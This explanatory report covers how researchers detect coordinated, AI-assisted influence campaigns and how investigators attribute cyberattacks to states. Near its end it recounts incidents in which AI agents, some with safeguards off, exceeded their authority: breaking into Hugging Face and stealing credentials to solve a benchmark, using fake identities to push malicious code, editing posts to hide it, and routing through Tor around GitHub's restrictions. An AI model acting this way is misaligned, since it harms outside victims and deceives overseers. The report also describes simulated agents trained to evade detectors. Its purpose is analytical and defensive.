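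The detector Binoculars scored the same on text from models that weren't used to set its threshold. The ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek may write similarly enough for one detector to cover them all. A model that someone has privately trained to write differently is a bigger problem for detection.

Wu and colleagues also added a third category, human writing that AI had polished, expanded or shortened. The best classifier for this task averaged 87.7, compared with 95.5 when it only had to separate human from AI text. Even correctly identifying AI-edited text would not help much in detecting influence campaigns, because many ordinary posts are also written by people and improved with AI.

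### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, Yang and Menczer found an early example of a network that was detectable by its coordination but mostly missed by AI-text detectors. While checking the accounts that had posted the chatbot phrase, they noticed that some kept linking to the same three dubious websites. They found 1,140 accounts that did this and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The network promoted cryptocurrency, and they did not connect it to a state.

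The accounts mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals but otherwise looked fairly human. They had profile descriptions, posted selfies and mixed original tweets with replies and retweets. Botometer, a widely used tool for spotting automated accounts, missed nearly all of them. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, gave their tweets scores near zero.

OpenAI's then-available text classifier did better. A threshold on each account's average tweet score separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human accounts with an F1 of 0.84. Yang and Menczer then applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen". Real AI accounts were probably rare, so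 false alarms far outnumbered them, as they do in hacking detection.

The network's structure was much more revealing. Each fox8 account had about 14 followers within the network, and this number varied far less than in ordinary communities. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the chatbot phrase.

### How to find coordinated accounts

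Researchers look for coordination by building a similarity network, a map in which lines join accounts that behave alike. Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024), in *IOHunter*, do this as follows:

1. For each account, list the links and hashtags it shared, the text it posted and the posts it retweeted. Make a separate list of retweets that came within 10 seconds of the original, because people rarely react that fast.
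2. Give rare items more weight. If *N* accounts are in the data and *nₖ* of them shared item *k*, a common choice of weight is *log(N / nₖ)*. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that five accounts shared then counts about 11 times as much as one that 5,000 shared.
3. Compare each pair of accounts and join those that are similar. With *aₖ* and *bₖ* as the two accounts' weighted counts for item *k*, the usual measure is *Σ aₖbₖ / √(Σ aₖ² · Σ bₖ²)*, which is 0 if they shared nothing in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.
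4. Repeat this for all five kinds of behaviour, then combine the results into one network. Two accounts are joined if they were similar in any of the five ways.

The next task is to find tightly connected groups. One method gives each account a centrality score, which is higher if the account is similar to other high-scoring accounts, and flags every account above a threshold. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), by Luca Luceri, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues, found that this method raised F1 by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with keeping only the strongest connections.

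AI can weaken some of these clues by wording every post differently. Researchers can instead compare what posts mean, but people who genuinely agree also write posts with similar meanings. In tests on one Iranian and one Chinese campaign, *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) found that networks based on meaning scored much lower than its best method, which tracked how users' behaviour changed over time. Rewording also doesn't hide shared links, and a campaign that exists to promote certain websites has to keep linking to them.

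### How GTG-54002 gave itself away

The fake news sites of GTG-54002 show how several modest clues can together link sites in a campaign. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The articles differed in tone to suit readers in different regions, but their text was still similar enough to match. A similarity network would link the sites by both wording and timing.

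If two unrelated sites each published an article on the conflict at a random moment in the same day, the chance of them doing so within three minutes of each other would be about 0.4 per cent. For five sites, it would be around one in ten billion. But newsrooms don't publish at random, and a press conference or news agency report can prompt dozens of them to run similar stories at once, so the timing alone could have had an innocent explanation.

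The technical evidence made that explanation much less likely. The sites' addresses were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all of the sites ran on shared hosting from a single installation of the software. Many unrelated sites use the same hosting company, but independent local newsrooms on different continents are unlikely to share one installation.

The accounts on X added a third set of connections. Most of the fake accounts that commented on the articles were created in June and July 2025, around the time the sites appeared. Many real people join X every month, so the creation dates were useful mainly because the accounts were also promoting the same sites.

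Anthropic could also connect the sites to a single Claude account and see the requests that produced the articles. Outside researchers could have found the matching articles, and perhaps the shared hosting, but only if they had known where to look among all the news published that day.

### Do coordination detectors work on new campaigns?

Twitter used to publish the posts of state-backed campaigns it had removed, and researchers use these archives to test detectors. Minici and colleagues' system, IOHunter, combines a similarity network with the text of each account's posts. They tested it on accounts from campaigns in six countries, mixed with accounts of ordinary users. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, again averaged over both classes.

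| Country | Trained on the same country | Trained only on the other five | The other five, plus 0.1% of this country's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 99.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Cuba | 98.9 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 98.8 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| Iran | 96.6 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| China | 92.9 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| Russia | 92.3 | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| Average | 96.4 | 79.3 | 82.7 |

The impressive scores in the first column come from an easy version of the problem. The system trained on 60 per cent of a country's accounts, which were already labelled, and then classified other accounts from the same dataset. This is useful to a platform that has identified part of a network and wants to find the rest.

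IOHunter's average score drops by 17 points when the campaign comes from a new country. Its score for China was 58.1, which is not much better than the score of about 49 it would get by labelling every account genuine. That baseline is so high because only 3.3 per cent of the accounts in the Chinese data belonged to the campaign.

A few labelled examples help. For China, 0.1 per cent of the training data is only about 14 accounts. In the much smaller Russian dataset, it would be less than one account, so the gain there is hard to interpret.

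The text and the network both contributed to detection. Minici and colleagues' average fell from 96.4 to 88.5 without the text and to 86.8 without the network. An operator who uses AI to vary the wording would therefore remove only some of the evidence.

### What if the fake accounts adapt?

The campaigns in Twitter's archives were not reacting to these detectors. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) simulates campaigns that adapt to a detector. Each AI agent controlled one fake account and chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A language model then wrote the post. The agents learned from whether the detector caught them, and the detector learned from the agents.

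They trained on 12 real campaigns and tested on eight others. In the table, a score of about 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Campaigns like those in training | A new state actor | Agents that had practised evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (BERT) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's detector, trained only on real campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
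| The same detector, also trained against agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A text-only detector was useless against the agents, and even IOHunter lost most of its advantage over guessing. Training against simulated opponents helped a great deal, but the last column overstates the new detector's performance because it was tested on the same agents it had trained against. In a fairer test, new agents could learn how to beat the finished detector, which missed between 18 and 23 per cent of them. On a new state actor, its lead over IOHunter was only 0.02, which is within the variation between training runs.

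The agents that were best at evading detection waited longer between posts and retweeted less, much like ordinary users. Agents that only tried to attract attention became easier to catch. They learned to retweet emotional posts about once a minute, as many of the archived campaigns had done. This suggests a trade-off between being popular and staying hidden, though one type of agent gained predicted engagement and lost very little of its ability to evade detection. That engagement was only a model's forecast, so real users might have ignored the posts.

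A campaign can be hard to detect even if it uses no AI, as the detector's results on Russian military intelligence (GRU) accounts show. When set to flag 10 per cent of honest accounts, the version trained only on real campaigns caught 90 per cent of the Internet Research Agency's accounts from Twitter's 2018 release, but only 42 per cent of the GRU's. The GRU accounts mostly posted by hand through Twitter's website, and only 14 per cent of their tweets were retweets. Training against agents raised the share of GRU accounts caught to 73 per cent. But a platform could not ban one honest user in ten, so it could use a detector like this only to choose accounts for people to investigate.

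### Campaigns nobody has caught

All of these scores depend on labels from campaigns that Twitter had already found. Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts. The platform catches 60 that retweet unusually fast and misses 40 that behave more like people. Researchers then train a detector on the 60, and it finds 57 of them. They would report that it catches 95 per cent, but if it finds none of the other 40, the true figure is 57 per cent. The test may also count those 40 as honest accounts, so a detector that found them would appear to be raising false alarms.

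The labels are also old. The archives that Tian and Rizoiu used end in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so operators could not have used it for any of the posts. They kept only campaigns in which at least 60 per cent of posts were in English, which leaves out much of what states publish. High scores on these posts are therefore weak evidence of how well detection would work on campaigns in 2026 that post AI-written text in several languages.

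Researchers now have difficulty getting newer data. Twitter ended their free access in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that this could make it impossible to repeat their study or find similar networks. For their 2025 experiments, Dawkins and colleagues had to rely on older collections of tweets, though these had the advantage of containing little AI text. Platforms can still run detectors on their own data, but outsiders have trouble checking how well those detectors work.

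*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) describes a statistical method that looks for new campaigns without labels. It uses signs of coordination and the stories being pushed, both of which an analyst defines in advance. Simulations in the paper suggest that the method helps under a wide range of conditions. An analyst who chooses the wrong signs could still miss a campaign, and the mistake would be hard to detect without labels.

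Simulations avoid the problem of unknown labels because the researchers know which accounts are fake. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates a campaign in ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. In one early phase, the fake accounts establish themselves on the platform before doing anything for the campaign, so a detector that looks for shared messages would have nothing to find. However, real operators may behave differently from the simulated accounts, which act as the researchers expect.

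AI companies could provide better labels, because they can identify some operations from requests to a model rather than from patterns of posting. Anthropic has published a sample of GTG-54002's sites and accounts and says a fuller list is available. If the platforms gave them the data, researchers could use such lists to test whether a coordination detector would have found the network without help. The lists would still leave out operators who run their own models. They would also include cases that no software found first. For example, Anthropic discovered the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates Russian influence.

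## Can a campaign still be traced to a state?

Investigators can still trace some campaigns to a state, but AI has made several of their usual clues less reliable. Operators' requests to AI models provide a new clue because they reveal a lot about the operators, but outsiders can rarely check this evidence. An attacker's conduct can also mislead investigators. In July 2026, an intrusion that looked like a deliberate attack turned out to come from an AI company's own tests.

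### How investigators build a case

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), written for the US Congress, describes how government investigators attribute cyberattacks. They start with the attack, including the techniques, the malware and what it did. They then trace the infrastructure, such as the servers that sent the malware its commands. Next they ask who would have a reason to attack this victim, and compare their findings with those of security companies, think tanks and the press. They also consider rival explanations.

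Language and working hours can also help trace a campaign. In February 2026, OpenAI described accounts that drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The users were mostly active during business hours in mainland China and wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used there, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones. These clues suggested where the users were, but not who employed them.

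Any one of these clues can mislead. Unrelated groups rent the same servers and buy the same tools, and an intruder can plant foreign words in malware to frame someone else. Governments sometimes also have intercepted messages or informants' accounts, which the public seldom sees. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy, lists both as sources of evidence for attribution, along with forensics, history and geopolitics. He adds that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions. Investigators may know who typed the commands without knowing who ordered the attack, as with GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic exposed.

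Some companies try to weigh evidence more systematically. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence arm of the American company Palo Alto Networks, gives each piece of evidence default scores for reliability and credibility, but analysts still have to turn the scores into a judgement.

### What does "high confidence" mean?

According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means investigators have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. Sophos, a British security company, seems to require less for "high confidence", which it uses for judgements that rest on good evidence from several sources but, it warns, may still be wrong. Neither definition gives a probability, so two organisations may mean different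 things by the same words.

A confidence level also applies only to the specific claim being made. Anthropic has high confidence that Russian state media received the output of four users it banned, which is a weaker claim than saying the Russian government ordered the work. In another case, an operator tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units. Anthropic calls the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than part of a state security body.

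Anthropic is also cautious about the espionage actor GTG-20006, describing its attribution only as "consistent with" public reporting that names Midnight Blizzard. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz", and the methods and targets fitted Russian espionage. Such evidence helps rule out other countries but is much less useful for choosing between Russia's intelligence services. To attribute the activity to Russia's foreign intelligence service, an analyst must accept both that the actor is Midnight Blizzard and that Midnight Blizzard belongs to that service. If the analyst were 85 per cent sure of the first claim and 95 per cent sure of the second, the conclusion would be about 81 per cent likely.

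### Which clues does AI weaken?

In the past, clumsy language helped expose foreign operators. The operator who approached people in Syria spoke no Arabic, but Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the dialect and military terms. An investigator who saw only the messages would probably have struggled to tell that a Chinese speaker was behind them.

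Programming style has become less useful for similar reasons. Programmers have their own habits and reuse old code, so a new program may resemble a group's earlier work. When a model writes the code, the model's style replaces much of the programmer's. Google recognised an AI-written exploit partly by its tutorial-like comments, and researchers have used decoys to identify the model behind an agent. But thousands of unrelated people may use the same model. Several groups in Anthropic's cases also used freely available attack frameworks.

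Infrastructure can lead investigators to the wrong person. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys to Claude, which mixed the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners. Working hours are also a weaker clue to who is responsible when agents keep running while their operators are away, as GTG-10007's did.

Anthropic concludes that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. The same hacktivist, working alone, exploited a previously undocumented flaw and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. To see how much this matters, let *S* mean that a state is responsible and *E* that the attack looks sophisticated. After seeing *E*, the odds that a state is responsible are

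*P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]*

Suppose states carry out 10 per cent of attacks, and 60 per cent of their attacks look sophisticated, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else's. A sophisticated-looking attack then has a 57 per cent chance of coming from a state. If AI raises the sophisticated share to 80 per cent for states and 60 per cent for everyone else, that chance falls to 13 per cent.

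AI does less to hide an operation's purpose. The operation in Syria singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China. Anthropic points out that the operator could use those relatives as leverage only with help from China's domestic security services. This targeting is better evidence of a state link than fluent Arabic or clever code would be.

### What operators tell the model

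Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists it later banned used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. But they repeatedly told Claude their institutions, roles and locations. The institutions' branding on their documents supported these claims, and public sources confirmed the roles of people involved.

The status reports that a Chinese user edited with ChatGPT also led to public evidence. One described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI recognised the name from the logo of a site it had linked in 2024 to the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage. Meta had already attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. These connections make the link to the police more credible than it would be from the user's claims alone.

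Internal documents don't always identify an employer. The people behind the tariff cartoons that OpenAI described also used ChatGPT to edit work reports and to assess risks from protests and crowd movements in Shanghai. One of them described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. These details did not show which institution employed them.

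A user who expects the company to read their conversations could also pretend to work for another country's ministry. A disciplined intelligence service may tell its staff never to mention their employer, or run its own model. Conversations are therefore most likely to expose careless operators.

### How well does automated attribution work?

Researchers have also tested whether software can identify the group behind an attack. CTIBench (2024) tests language models on this task, among others, and AthenaBench followed in 2025. Other researchers train models specifically for threat intelligence, as *Minerva* (2026) does with reinforcement learning.

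Specialised training can make models much better at identifying threat actors. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o identified the right actor 40.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 and 83.7 per cent for two much smaller specialised models. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what the best models can do.

In one of its mistakes in the study, OpenAI's o1 described an attacker only as an "outside attacker" when the expected answer was Mirai. The test was also flawed here, because Mirai is malware that many people have used, so naming it would not have identified who was responsible either.

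Real reports are also harder for language models than short extracts. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words, while earlier studies used sentences or short paragraphs. The models did poorly at extracting information, even though the reports covered groups that were publicly known by 2020 and should have been familiar.

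A malware classifier that must choose from a list of known groups will attribute an unknown group's work to one of them. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) trains separate classifiers for each group and allows the system to leave a sample unattributed. The researchers tested this on their smaller dataset by removing one group at a time from the training data and running the system on the full test set, which still included that group.

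The system achieved higher precision than earlier published work on the same malware. But precision is the share of a system's attributions that are correct, so a system that makes few attributions can score well while leaving most cases unsolved.

Errors in the test data also make these scores less reliable. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025) merges the different names that companies use for the same group, and estimates that 96.4 per cent of its attribution labels are accurate, which leaves about one in 28 wrong. When a label is wrong, a system would gain marks for repeating the analyst's mistake and lose them for correcting it.

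Attackers can also imitate each other. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes false-flag detection among its attribution tasks and gives the example of text planted in malware to mimic another group's tools. A model could probably make such imitation easier, and it can copy a person's writing, as in the impersonation of the Iranian activist. None of the scores above measures how well investigators can identify who is behind text or code written by a model.

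### When no state was behind the attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model the system used, suggesting it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Hugging Face did not blame a state, and it correctly noted that the agents' software seemed to come from security research.

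The attackers were the OpenAI agents that had gone looking for a benchmark's solutions, with some safeguards switched off for the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

OpenAI had the records but took a week to connect them to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on its research systems led it to investigate. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had found this evidence separately,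 and an unrelated attacker would be unlikely to match the credentials, the server name and the storage account.

A second case became public on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

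In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. After being challenged, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| What an outsider might see | A natural suspicion | What happened |
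|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and spreading access at Hugging Face | Espionage or planned sabotage | Agents were trying to solve a test |
| Private data copied from Hugging Face | Theft for intelligence or sale | Agents wanted material related to the test |
| Fake identities promoting malicious code | A plot against the software's users | An agent was trying to finish an exercise |
| Traffic through Tor, an anonymity network | An attempt to hide who was responsible | An agent was getting around GitHub's restrictions |

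Investigators often infer attackers' motives from their actions, but an AI agent may steal or deceive because doing so helps it complete an assigned task. This conduct is therefore weak evidence that any person wanted to harm the victim. Even with full records, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

A state could exploit this uncertainty by passing off a deliberate intrusion as a test that went wrong. Investigators would need the agent's instructions to disprove that claim, and the state would hold them. But both incidents happened under unusual test conditions, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere. In the criminal and espionage cases that Anthropic describes, people still generally chose the targets.

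### Can outsiders trust the companies?

AI companies judge these cases from private logs and decide what to publish. They also have commercial and national interests. OpenAI's report on Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres calls such infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin.

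TechSpot suggested that OpenAI might want to portray opposition to data centres as a Chinese campaign. It noted that 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre near their home, and that electricity prices had risen by up to 267 per cent near the centres. These figures do not show that OpenAI was wrong about where the accounts came from.

Companies' first accounts can also be incomplete. On 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted OpenAI describing one of the models as "an even more capable pre-release model". The later technical report says the main model was a research prototype not intended for release. A week after OpenAI's first account, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted how much the two companies had disclosed.

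Business interests can suppress an attribution as well as encourage one. In February, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report that Palo Alto Networks chose not to link a global spying campaign to China. A draft by Unit 42, the company's own analysts, had made the link, but two unnamed sources said the company feared retaliation against itself or its customers. The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* argued in response that companies need to consider their national interest as well as their financial one. That might produce more attributions, but it would give readers another reason to suspect bias.

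The Congressional Research Service trusts US court findings, indictments and official statements most, followed by companies' research, then press reports based on unnamed officials, and last, claims by victims or on social media. It notes that companies usually lack access to classified intelligence. AI companies partly make up for this because they may have the attacker's own words. Government statements also need supporting evidence, because governments have political interests.

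Outside evidence can support a company's judgement even if its logs stay private. The All Eyes on Wagner project gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and independently confirmed who was involved. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda network, which Anthropic judged to be domestic. Anthropic's findings about the surveillance company S2T matched a product brochure that journalists at Forbidden Stories had found in leaked files three years earlier. Shared indicators of compromise can provide similar support.

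This support is weaker when the investigations are not fully independent. If a tip names a suspect, the company that receives it may look mainly for evidence against that suspect. A matching post can prove that a user's text reached a fake account, but not who paid the user. Companies that blame a state could have outside reviewers examine the logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings and worked with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.
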